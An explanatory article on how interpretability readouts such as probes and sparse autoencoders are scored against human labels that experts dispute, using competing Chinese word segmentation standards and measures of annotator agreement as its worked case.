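# Validating interpretability findings against human categories that experts dispute

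## What is compared when a model's internals are checked against human labels

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of its evidence comes from extracting something from the network's internal state and counting how often it agrees with a set of human categories, such as nouns and verbs. The reference scheme is the set of categories together with the rules for applying them. The gold label is the single label that a dataset treats as correct for an item, and the readout is whatever the researcher extracts from the network. When agreement is high, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the category. That conclusion takes the reference scheme for granted, but in many fields experts disagree about it.

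Chinese word segmentation, the task of dividing Chinese text into words, shows the difficulty clearly. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so an annotator has to decide at each interval (the gap between two neighbouring characters) whether a word ends there. The usual notation records these decisions by labelling each character: B for the beginning of a word, M for the middle, E for the end, and S for a single character that is a word by itself. In *Does Chinese BERT Encode Word Structure?*, Wang, Cui and Zhang (2020) divide 宁波港多渠道利用外资, roughly "Ningbo Port uses foreign investment through many channels", into four words, 宁波港 / 多渠道 / 利用 / 外资, labelled BME BME BE BE. Annotators agree on the characters, so they can differ only about the intervals, and every difference has an exact location. Yet linguists have no agreed definition of a Chinese word, and several official segmentation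 standards (written sets of rules for the division) give different answers. Many Chinese language models also read text one character at a time, so nothing in their input marks the words.

### From activations to a readout

The language models in this literature are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which in many Chinese models are single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector with information from the others. The numbers at a given layer are called activations. Wang and colleagues used the Chinese version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. It has 12 layers, and each layer represents a character with 768 numbers.

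Attention heads move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes weights over the tokens in the text, adding up to one, and mixes in the other tokens' content in those proportions. Heads often specialise. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists some that attend to adjacent tokens and others that follow syntactic dependencies. Researchers can use these weights as a readout without further training. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes tiny transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires knowing the most recent bracket still open. At closing positions, the head in the second layer put 98 per cent or more of its weight on that bracket, compared with about 1.3 per cent if attention were spread evenly.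 In Chinese BERT, a researcher would look for a head that links the last character of a word to its first. But the model has 144 heads, and choosing the best one already requires consulting the labels.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on human labels to predict them from a model's activations, while the model's own weights stay frozen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the linear form as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities. For segmentation, h belongs to one character, W has a row for each of the labels B, M, E and S, and the most probable label is the probe's answer. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) probes add one or more nonlinear layers between h and the answer.

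Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, learn features without labels. They are based on the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). The autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions, x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights z are zero. Training typically minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Each direction d is a learned feature, and its weight z measures how strongly it fires on a given token. To score a feature against a segmentation standard, a researcher can set a threshold on z and count each firing above it as a prediction that a word ends there. The researcher doesn't use the labels until it is time to pick a feature, but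 there are many to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had 73,728 directions. With so many candidates, some will match almost any labels by luck, so the researcher needs separate data for picking a feature and scoring it.

### The score and the four claims behind it

Precision is the share of units in the readout that also appear in the gold labels, and recall is the share of gold units that also appear in the readout. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which lies nearer to the lower of the two. A method that proposes a boundary everywhere gets perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers its F1.

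Suppose a probe divides the Ningbo sentence into 宁波 / 港 / 多 / 渠道 / 利用 / 外资. Two of its six words, 利用 and 外资, are among the four gold words, so precision is 2/6, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.40. If we count boundaries instead, the probe places five, including all three in the gold division, so precision is 3/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.75. The two extra boundaries separate "Ningbo" from "port" and "many" from "channels", which a reasonable person might well prefer.

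So what does the 0.40 count against? A match between readout and labels needs four things to be true together:

- the model has the structure in question;
- the method reads that structure correctly;
- the annotators applied the scheme's labels correctly;
- the scheme divides the material well.

In the Ningbo case, the score would be 0.40 under any of four explanations. The model may have no representation of words at all, or the probe may have misread it. The annotator may have made a mistake, if the standard's rules call for 宁波 / 港. Or the standard may join 宁波 and 港 when they are better kept separate.

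A low score can be traced to a single cause only when the researcher already knows most of the answers. Korznikov and colleagues created such a case by generating artificial activations from 3,200 directions they chose themselves, so the structure was certainly there and the "labels" were certainly right. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. The low recovery was therefore a failure of the autoencoders alone. Work on a real model gives a milder warning of the same kind. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and just 30 per cent of the features recurred. Failing to find a feature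 for a category is thus weak evidence that the model lacks that category.

With ordinary human labels, it is harder to tell why a probe's output differs from the label. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared the mistakes of linear and MLP probes for parts of speech. The gold labels mark "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective. The MLP probe also predicted adjective, while the linear probe predicted noun, which Hewitt and Liang counted as an error. But "rental" is a noun in many other sentences, and they call the distinction between a modified noun and a noun compound "quite subtle". The linear probe may have decoded the model's representation incorrectly, or it may have correctly decoded a distinction that differs from the one in the labels.

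### Two controls for a high score

High scores need equally careful interpretation. A probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples, and if the activations identify each word, it can memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. The score then reflects the annotators' scheme, learned from the training labels, more than any grammar in the model.

Hewitt and Liang devised the control task to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary one part-of-speech tag at random, out of 45, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with such labels; a probe can only recognise the word and memorise its tag. Accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task is the probe's selectivity. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found:

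| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same in the first column, but the second column shows that the large MLP could learn nonsense labels almost as well as English grammar, so its 97.3 is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to recover from the first.

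The control's random labels must be assigned according to the feature that a probe might use as a shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. In Chinese word segmentation, the obvious shortcut is the identity of the character. For example, 的, a grammatical particle, is nearly always a word by itself. A control for segmentation would therefore give each distinct character a fixed random label from B, M, E and S.

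*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the logic of control tasks. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that success on random labels may not come entirely from the probe, as control tasks assume it does. That seems right, since the activations supply the word's identity. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the category.

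The other standard control is to train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Comparing the two scores isolates what training the network has added. Often most of the score remains without it. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3 per cent on an untrained network that ran on top of ELMo's word vectors, less than a point below the trained first layer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turned the comparison into a statistical test, with 100 random re-initialisations of BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The researchers caution that the remaining layers may still hold plenty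 of part-of-speech information, because much of it is already available in the token vectors and is still there after random layers have processed them.

Learned features need this baseline too, even though they are made without labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and in many settings got interpretability scores close to those from the trained models (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). But features from the random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. On a test of how well individual features match known concepts, these versions scored 0.69, against 0.72 for fully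 trained ones, so a 0.7 match between a feature and a human category is much less impressive than it sounds.

Neither control tests whether the scheme divides its material well. The control task reassigns the scheme's own labels at random, and the untrained network is scored against the same gold labels as the trained one. A bad scheme can therefore pass both, as long as its labels follow from context in some regular way. If one standard treats 宁波港 as a single word and another splits it, a probe can learn either rule, and could do so with good selectivity and a clear margin over random weights. Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five datasets that follow different standards, and the probes reached a word F1 of around 90 per cent.

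One limit of probing, according to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that the researcher must choose the property in advance, and in practice it will be one that somebody has already annotated. Feldhus and Kopf add that a fixed set of concepts can miss those the model has learned on its own. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require concepts fixed in advance, but scoring its features against labels does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) state more bluntly in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that interpretability "lacks true concept labels".

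### Decoding a category and using it

Even a probe that passes both controls shows only that a category can be decoded from the model's activations. Testing whether the model uses the category requires an intervention. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the information and measures how much worse the model performs its ordinary task. For a probe with a single direction w, the method replaces each activation vector h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which deletes the part of h that lies along w. As Belinkov recounts, Elazar and colleagues found that a high probing score did not necessarily come with a large drop in performance.

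The bracket experiment used undisputed labels and still showed a gap between what can be decoded from a model and what the model relies on. Sharma and colleagues could decode three quantities from their transformers: the number of open brackets, the distance between two brackets in the nesting, and which bracket had opened last. Deleting the directions for the number of open brackets did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the head's attention to the last-opened bracket reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. The other quantities may still be used, since further interventions suggested that they help direct the attention head. The models were also small, with two layers and one head per layer.

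A category, or an ingredient of it, can also matter a good deal to a model even when probes for it score low. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations at an object's position changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, the probes did well but the swaps had no effect.

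Interventions have their own uncertainties. Barez and colleagues note that unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the further requirement that a deletion should remove all of the target property and nothing unrelated. The second part of that requirement is difficult to meet for disputed categories. If two segmentation standards agree at most intervals, the directions that a probe finds for one will probably overlap heavily with those for the other. Deleting either would then damage the model's predictions, and a researcher who had tried only one standard could easily take the damage as support for that standard in particular.

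## How Chinese segmentation standards differ

Two segmentation standards can agree at most intervals between characters and still produce different words, because their writers relied on different tests of what a word is. One test, free occurrence, comes from Leonard Bloomfield's 1933 definition of a word as the smallest unit of speech that can meaningfully stand alone. Under this test, a morpheme (the smallest piece of language with a meaning) that cannot stand alone is bound and should join its neighbour. Chinese morphemes can be more or less free. According to *Eastward Flows the Great River* (2013), 鸡 "chicken" is a free word but 鸭 "duck" is not fully one, because speakers often use it in a two-syllable form. Xia adds in *The Segmentation Guidelines for the Penn Chinese Treebank (3.0)* that many morphemes that stood alone in older Chinese are bound today, and that the older usage still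 makes it hard to tell free morphemes from bound ones.

Another test is whether the meaning follows from the parts. 龙眼 is literally "dragon eye" but names a fruit, the longan, so this test counts it as one word, even though 龙 "dragon" can stand alone. 江水 "river water" means what its parts suggest, so it counts as two. Yet the Penn Chinese Treebank, a corpus of sentences with hand-made syntax trees, would count 江水 as one word, because Xia's rule for a noun modifying another noun is based on length. A modifying noun of one or two characters forms a single word with a one-character noun after it.

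The insertion test is whether anything can come between the parts. It conflicts with the meaning test on 帮忙 "to help", which consists of 帮 "help" and 忙 "busy". The meaning suggests one word, but speakers also say 帮他的忙 "do him a favour", with 他的 "his" in the middle. *Parsing Through Boundaries in Chinese Word Segmentation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two rival analyses. In one, 帮 and 忙 occupy separate positions in the sentence. In the other, the phrase is a shortened form of 帮忙他的帮忙, so the word never splits. Xia segments 头疼 (head + ache) differently depending on context, as two words in 我头很疼 "I have a headache", where 很 "very" intervenes, but as one word in 他让我很头疼 "he gives me a headache". Linguists disagree even about whether a plain adjective and noun, such as 白海豹 "white seal", form a compound word or a phrase, a question that Yang calls unsettled.

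Dictionaries don't resolve much of the disagreement either. In *Word Segmentation needs change*, Dong, Dong and Hao looked up seven two-character strings beginning with 身 "body" in three popular dictionaries, which agreed on only three of the strings. None of the dictionaries listed 身为 "in one's capacity as", the most common of the seven on the web. The researchers also found that popular dictionaries had entries for "appendicitis" and "lower limbs" but not for 猪肉 "pork" or 鸡蛋 "egg".

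Xia concludes that no single test is sufficient. Some tests apply to only a few constructions, and others, such as how general a rule of combination must be to count as grammar, have no objective cut-off. The guidelines therefore give the treebank's annotators a decision for each construction, so they don't weigh the tests themselves. Xia's team made these decisions using every test on the list except generality and frequency.

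### What the standards are for

The mainland national standard, GB 13715, took effect in 1993 as a set of rules for software that processes Chinese. Huang, Chen and colleagues (1997) point out in *Segmentation Standard for Chinese Natural Language Processing* that it explicitly distinguishes its "segmentation unit" from the linguistic word. Their own standard, from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, is also meant for language processing, but its unit approximates an entry in the mental lexicon. The unit is the smallest string with its own meaning and a constant grammatical function. A string counts as a unit if its meaning or grammatical category can't be predicted from its parts. For example, 出入 combines the verbs "exit" and "enter" into a noun meaning "discrepancy". High frequency also counts in favour of treating a string as a unit, although Xia left that test out.

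The Academia Sinica standard has three levels. At the lowest level, software keeps strings found in a reference lexicon and splits everything else into single characters. The middle level also keeps words formed by regular rules. The highest level, an ideal for the future, recovers every linguistic word. The same sentence can be segmented differently at each level, so a researcher who reports agreement with this standard needs to name the level.

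Xia wrote the Penn rules for syntactic annotation, so they define a word roughly as whatever can fill one word's place in a syntax tree. An appendix compares them with the mainland and Academia Sinica rules. The mainland rules separate a surname from a given name, as in 王 / 鸣, while the other two keep the full name together. Only the Academia Sinica rules detach the plural suffix 们 in 学生们 "students". All three treat simple reduplication as one unit, including 看看 "have a look" and 高高兴兴 "happy". The mainland and Academia Sinica rules split 喜欢不喜欢 "like or not" into three units but treat the shortened form 喜不喜欢 as one.

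Some rules depend on syllable counts. Under the mainland rules, a verb and its result form one unit if the result has one syllable (打破 "break") and two units if it has more (扫 / 干净 "sweep clean"). 走上来 "walk up" is two units under the mainland rules and one under Academia Sinica's. Xia has annotators record both analyses by first dividing 走上来 into 走 / 上来, then grouping the pieces as one word when they build the tree.

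Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia are best known for annotated corpora. Peking University marked word boundaries, parts of speech and pronunciation in text from the *People's Daily* newspaper, as a general resource for language processing. Microsoft's corpus marks word boundaries and named entities, and treats most names as single words. City University of Hong Kong provided a corpus in traditional characters, which became a standard benchmark through a 2005 competition for segmentation software, the second SIGHAN bakeoff. In Gong, Li and colleagues (2017), *Multi-Grained Chinese Word Segmentation*, a list of frequent differences between three of the corpora includes these:

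| String | Penn Chinese Treebank | Peking University | Microsoft Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 中华人民共和国 "People's Republic of China" | 中华 / 人民 / 共和国 | one word | one word |
| 塞尔维亚共和国 "Republic of Serbia" | 塞尔维亚 / 共和国 | 塞尔维亚 / 共和国 | one word |
| 上午十一时 "11 a.m." | 上午 / 十一时 | 上午 / 十一时 | one word |
| 各国 "each country" | 各 / 国 | one word | one word |
| 看出 "find out" | one word | 看 / 出 | 看 / 出 |
| 演唱者 "singer" | one word | one word | 演唱 / 者 |

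Words in the Microsoft corpus are the longest on average, at 1.71 characters, compared with 1.67 for Peking University and 1.63 for the treebank. But Microsoft's is the only one of the three corpora in which the suffix 者 "-er" is split off. A corpus can have long units for names and still separate suffixes, so average word length is a poor guide to how a particular string is segmented.

### Granularity and crossing segments

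A short sentence from He, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Neural Solution for Multi-Criteria Word Segmentation*, shows how badly a word score can exaggerate such differences. 李乐到达奔驰公司 means "Li Le arrives at the Benz company":

- Peking University: 李 / 乐 / 到达 / 奔驰 / 公司
- Microsoft Research: 李乐 / 到达 / 奔驰公司

Only 到达 "arrive" is a word in both divisions. If we take Microsoft's division as the gold standard, Peking University's has a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1/3, for an F1 of 0.25. But the two agree at five of the seven intervals between characters. They differ only between 李 and 乐 and between 奔驰 and 公司, where Peking University adds a boundary. Every Microsoft boundary is therefore also a Peking University boundary, and the two disagree only about how finely to divide a name.

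The Academia Sinica and City University corpora fall in between. Both keep Li Le's name whole but separate "Benz" from "company". They write "Benz" differently, 賓士 in one and 平治 in the other. If we apply their segmentation to the same characters, its F1 is 0.67 against Peking University's and 0.57 against Microsoft's.

A readout from a model might give 李乐 / 到 / 达奔 / 驰 / 公司. One of its five words, 李乐, matches one of Microsoft's three, so its F1 is also 0.25. But 达奔 is a crossing segment, a proposed word that joins part of one accepted word to part or all of the next. It joins the end of "arrive" to the beginning of "Benz", and merging or splitting whole words from any of the four corpora could not produce it.

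Crossing can be defined exactly by numbering the positions in the sentence from 0, before the first character, to 8, after the last, and writing each word as its start and end. Two words (a, b) and (c, d) cross when a < c < b < d, or the same with the words exchanged. Otherwise one contains the other or they don't overlap. Here 达奔 is (3, 5) and 奔驰 is (4, 6), so they cross. The readout has missed the accepted boundary at 4 and placed one at 5, in the middle of 奔驰. In a difference of granularity, any stretch of text has either missed boundaries or added ones, but not both.

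Words from different established standards almost never partly overlap without one containing the other. Gong and colleagues combined three divisions of each sentence, one made by human annotators and two that a conversion model predicted under the other corpora's standards. Only about 0.08 per cent of words overlapped in this way, and a manual check traced nearly all of these to conversion errors. The words could therefore be arranged in a tree, with short words inside longer ones. In 1,500 sentences that annotators then corrected by hand, 28.4 per cent of words were part of such a nested structure, and 94.4 per cent of those had just two levels.

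There are exceptions, however, including one in Gong and colleagues' list. The treebank divides 市场占有率 "market share" as 市场 / 占有率, "market" plus "occupancy rate", while Microsoft divides it as 市场占有 / 率, "market occupancy" plus "rate". Microsoft's first word crosses the treebank's second. Both analyses make sense because the suffix 率 "rate" can attach to one word or to the whole phrase. So before counting a crossing segment as an error, a researcher should check it against several standards, especially near a suffix.

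### Inconsistency within a corpus

Annotators don't always follow their own standard. Gong and colleagues found that the Peking University corpus and the treebank each sometimes keep 最大 "biggest" whole and sometimes split it. Microsoft's corpus keeps 核武器 "nuclear weapon" and 副总统 "vice-president" whole but splits 核 / 技术 "nuclear technology" and 副 / 主任 "deputy director".

About 3 per cent of characters in the Peking University training data for the 2005 bakeoff are inconsistently segmented, according to Chi Xiu's 2013 doctoral thesis at Beijing University of Technology, as cited by Gong and colleagues. This figure counts characters, so it doesn't translate directly into a share of wrong words, but it is still large compared with the errors of modern segmenters. In *RethinkCWS* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a segmenter built on BERT reached an F1 of 96.5 on the Peking University corpus, 3.5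 points below a perfect score, and some of that gap may come from the labels.

Fu and colleagues devised a measure of how consistently a training set labels a word. For a string w with labels k, they divide the number of times w has those labels by the number of times it occurs at all:

ψ(w, k) = count(w with labels k) / count(w)

If 图书馆 "library" occurs ten times, seven as a complete word (BME) and three as the beginning of a longer one (BMM), then ψ is 0.7 for BME and 0.3 for BMM. A string missing from the training set gets 0. The BERT segmenter performed much worse on words with low consistency in all seven corpora tested. Low consistency can reflect ambiguity rather than careless annotation. Huang and colleagues give the example of 把手, which is either the noun "handle" or a preposition followed by "hand". A perfect annotator would label it in two ways, so finding real inconsistencies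 requires looking at the sentences.

### Measuring and removing the differences

Fu and colleagues measure how well one corpus predicts the labels of another by averaging ψ over the words in a test set, weighted by frequency. On Microsoft's test set, Microsoft's own training set scores 78.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Peking University's scores 75.5. The gap is wider on Peking University's test set, where Peking University's own training set scores 77.3 and Microsoft's scores 69.8.

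Since unseen words count as zero, a corpus about different topics lowers these scores even if its annotators follow identical rules. The measure also counts a string wherever it occurs, including inside longer words. 人 "person" is a word by itself in some places and the first character of 人民 "people" in others, so its ψ stays below 1 even if every label is right. This is probably the main reason no corpus comes near 100 on its own test set. Even so, the measure correlated strongly with how well segmenters trained on one corpus performed on another. A segmenter trained on Peking University's data scored 11 per cent lower on Microsoft's test set than one trained on Microsoft's own data. Across all pairs of corpora, the loss ranged from 2.1 to 16 per cent.

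A single network can still learn several standards at once. He et al. trained one on four corpora, adding a marker at each end of every sentence to indicate which standard to follow. F1 rose on all four corpora, by up to 1.1 points, compared with networks trained on one corpus each. The standards probably rely on most of the same knowledge about Chinese and differ in rules that a network can switch between, since mixing standards with little in common should have lowered F1.

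The alternative is to bring corpora to a common segmentation level. Cheng, Duh and Matsumoto (2017), in *Towards a Consistent Segmentation Level across Multiple Chinese Word Segmentation Corpora*, converted the Peking University and Microsoft data to a shared, finer division. Their system segmented text at that level, then grouped the pieces back into either standard, and achieved the best F-scores at the time on both. The success of the grouping is further evidence that the two standards differ mainly in granularity.

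Shen, Li and colleagues (2016) re-annotated the whole Penn Chinese Treebank in *Consistent Word Segmentation, Part-of-Speech Tagging and Dependency Labelling Annotation for Chinese Language*. They objected to how it treats bound morphemes, which can't stand alone as words. Under its rule, 进化论 "theory of evolution" is one word because 论 "theory" is bound, but 进化 / 理论, which has the same meaning and structure, is two because 理论 "theory" is free. The same rule makes 反对自由贸易者 "people who are against free trade" a single word because it ends in the suffix 者.

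Shen and colleagues instead split everything except names and idioms into pieces of one or two characters, using a list of permitted two-character patterns. For example, 透明度 "transparency" became 透明 / 度. The number of tokens rose from 493,938 to 516,581, and the share of test words missing from the training data fell from 14.67 to 12.82 per cent. A segmenter's F1 rose from 97.28 to 97.76, but the two scores use different reference segmentations, and the new one has fewer long words that the segmenter could get wrong.

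Chen and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with syntax. They took a Chinese treebank called GSD, which divides text finely, and merged its tokens to match the output of three segmentation tools. Then they trained a dependency parser, a program that links each word to the word it depends on, on each version:

| Division | Tokens in the test set | Correct links (%) | Correct links with correct labels (%) |
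|---|---|---|---|
| GSD | 12,012 | 80.05 | 77.11 |
| LTP | 10,703 | 76.13 | 72.88 |
| Penn Chinese Treebank | 10,856 | 74.51 | 71.38 |
| Peking University | 10,890 | 73.21 | 70.17 |

Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the scores directly, because every merger changes the tree being scored. The scores therefore don't establish that GSD's division suits Chinese syntax best. GSD divides 天文台 "observatory" into 天文 "astronomy" and 台 "platform", with a link between them. If LTP makes it one word, the link disappears, and so does the point the parser could have earned for it. Links inside compounds may well be easier to parse than average, so removing them could lower the score even if the parser did equally well on the rest.

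The row names also need some caution, because software produced the divisions in the last three rows, with no human correction. The tool for the Penn Chinese Treebank treated 医学人文博物馆 "Medical Humanities Museum" as one word, whereas Xia's rules for institutional names would normally divide it. Comparing tools can therefore misrepresent the standards they are supposed to follow.

### Convention or claim about language

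Segmentation standards that look arbitrary can still be sound engineering conventions. They need to be consistent and useful, but the words they define need not be natural units of Chinese. Xia is open about this. Where linguists disagree about a construction, the guidelines use one analysis, in a form that is easy to convert into the others. In Xia's judgement, most of the differences from the mainland and Academia Sinica rules matter little for parsing or for interpreting a sentence, and simple programs can convert many of them.

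Huang and colleagues argue that successfully establishing a segmentation standard would show that word boundaries are psychologically real in Chinese. But people can apply a clear rule consistently whether or not it reflects anything in a speaker's mind. After Shen and colleagues replaced the treebank's division with their own, pairs of trained annotators agreed on 99.10 per cent of the segmentation in a sample of 100 sentences. If high agreement showed that a division was psychologically real, it would show that 透明 / 度 was too. Evidence of psychological reality has to come from speakers who haven't learned the rules, and they often disagree about where words end.

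In contrast to Huang, Dong and colleagues argue that "word" is a foreign concept poorly suited to Chinese. They propose that software divide text into characters, which it can do almost without error, and combine them later as the task requires. They point out that English software can process a sentence without first joining "United" and "Nations". Yet their own examples show that some grouping is hard to avoid. A translation program of the time failed to recognise 外卖郎 "takeaway delivery boy" as a unit and produced "take-Lang". The program needed to group the three characters, but not to classify them as a word or a phrase.

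That distinction affects what interpretability researchers can conclude when a probe matches a standard. If a probe recovers Microsoft's boundaries, the model's activations contain enough information to follow Microsoft's convention. If the same probe splits 李乐 into surname and given name, it departs from that convention but isn't wrong about Chinese, because the mainland standard requires that split. 达奔, however, would be an error, because none of the standards discussed here allows it.

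## Measuring how far people agree and how the model compares

Annotators who have studied a written standard can agree on nearly every interval. Ordinary readers agree less, and the more they disagree, the less a mismatch between the model and a reader can show. If two competent readers differ at one interval in ten, a readout that differs from each of them at the same rate performs like a third reader. A researcher therefore needs to measure how far people agree before judging the model, and the result depends heavily on the choice of statistic.

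### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. In segmentation the items are intervals, and the labels are "boundary" and "no boundary". But two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time, and they would agree more often if one label were much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

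κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if both annotators kept their own label frequencies but labelled independently. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators each mark boundaries at 60 of 100 intervals and agree on 92 of the intervals, with 56 boundaries in common. By chance they would both mark 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of intervals and both leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent unmarked, so chance agreement pₑ is 0.52 and kappa is 0.40/0.48 = 0.83. Now suppose they search 100 passages for a rare concept such as sarcasm, each marks five, and they again agree on 92. Chance agreement is now 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is only 0.015/0.095 = 0.16. They have one marked passage in common, and the other 91 agreements are passages that neither marked. Many learned features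 fire on only a small share of tokens, so a claim that a feature matches a human label 92 per cent of the time means little without the label's frequency.

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs who agree. If 15 of 20 readers mark a boundary, 105 of the 190 pairs agree that there is one and 10 agree that there isn't, so the share is 115/190, or 0.61. The average share over all items replaces pₒ, and pₑ is calculated from the whole group's label frequencies. Every item needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different items.

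Krippendorff's alpha does not have that requirement. It is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works when some labels are missing, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point harmfulness scale, ratings of 1 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses alpha to compare 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, in many of which different people labelled different items.

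All three coefficients require every annotator to label the same fixed list of items. Annotators can all label the same intervals, but when they divide a sentence differently, they produce different words. Researchers who compare words therefore treat one annotator's division as the gold standard and compute the other's precision and recall. Swapping the annotators swaps precision and recall, so their average stays the same. This average does not correct for chance agreement.

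### How far Chinese readers agree

Sproat, Gale and colleagues reported an early measurement of agreement in *A Stochastic Finite-State Word-Segmentation Algorithm for Chinese* (1996), which describes a segmenter they built for software that reads text aloud. They gave 100 random sentences (4,372 characters) to six native speakers, three from Taiwan and three from the mainland. To avoid imposing a definition of a word, they asked the speakers to mark every place where they might plausibly pause when reading aloud. Agreement between two speakers, measured as the average of word precision and recall, ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 across the 15 pairs, with a mean of 0.76.

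Two decades later, Wang, Huang and colleagues reported much higher figures in *Word intuition agreement among Chinese speakers* (2017). Huang also co-wrote the Academia Sinica standard, but Wang is not the Wang who probed Chinese BERT. They asked volunteers recruited online to put a slash at every word boundary they perceived, in eight sessions of 19 sentences each. After data cleaning, each of the 152 sentences had 123 to 143 valid responses. The median raw agreement between pairs of volunteers was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the session, and the median Cohen's kappa was 0.82 to 0.86. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.78.

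Most of the gap between the two kappas comes from a few people who agreed with hardly anyone. The lowest Cohen's kappa for any pair was 0.02, and such pairs lower a mean but not a median. Averaging the session means for Cohen's kappa instead of the medians reduces the figure from 0.84 to about 0.81. The remaining 0.03 of the gap comes from the different ways the two kappas correct for chance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that Chinese speakers agree "almost perfectly" on what a word is. The phrase comes from a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, where it covers values from 0.81 upwards, but Landis and Koch called the scale's divisions arbitrary. A more serious concern is that Wang and colleagues discarded a third of the responses, including any that divided even one sentence entirely into single characters or contained a segment longer than seven characters. Many of these responses were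 probably careless, but a reader with an unusually fine or coarse idea of a word would give the same answers, so excluding them may have raised the agreement.

To check the quality of what remained, Wang and colleagues distinguished three kinds of segment, using 这是好东西 "this is a good thing":

- 好东 is nonsensical, because it joins "good" to the first half of 东西 "thing". In the terms used earlier, it is a crossing segment.
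- 东西 is indivisible. Its characters mean "east" and "west", so splitting it destroys the meaning.
- 这是 "this is" is optional. It makes sense as one unit or as two.

Readers are counted as making an error only when they produce a nonsensical segment or split an indivisible one. In the 24 sentences checked, they made 875 such errors in 68,375 segments, or 1.3 per cent. Pairs of readers disagreed at 8 to 11 per cent of intervals on average, so errors can explain only a small part of the disagreement, and most of it must concern optional segments.

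Readers also agreed almost unanimously on some strings that linguists dispute. 江水 "river water" fails Bloomfield's test because both its parts are free words, yet 141 of 142 readers kept it whole, and nobody split it in two. When readers departed from the dictionary, they usually made longer units. For example, 63 of 142 treated 草地 "grassland" as neither one word nor two, and many of them joined it to the following 上 "on".

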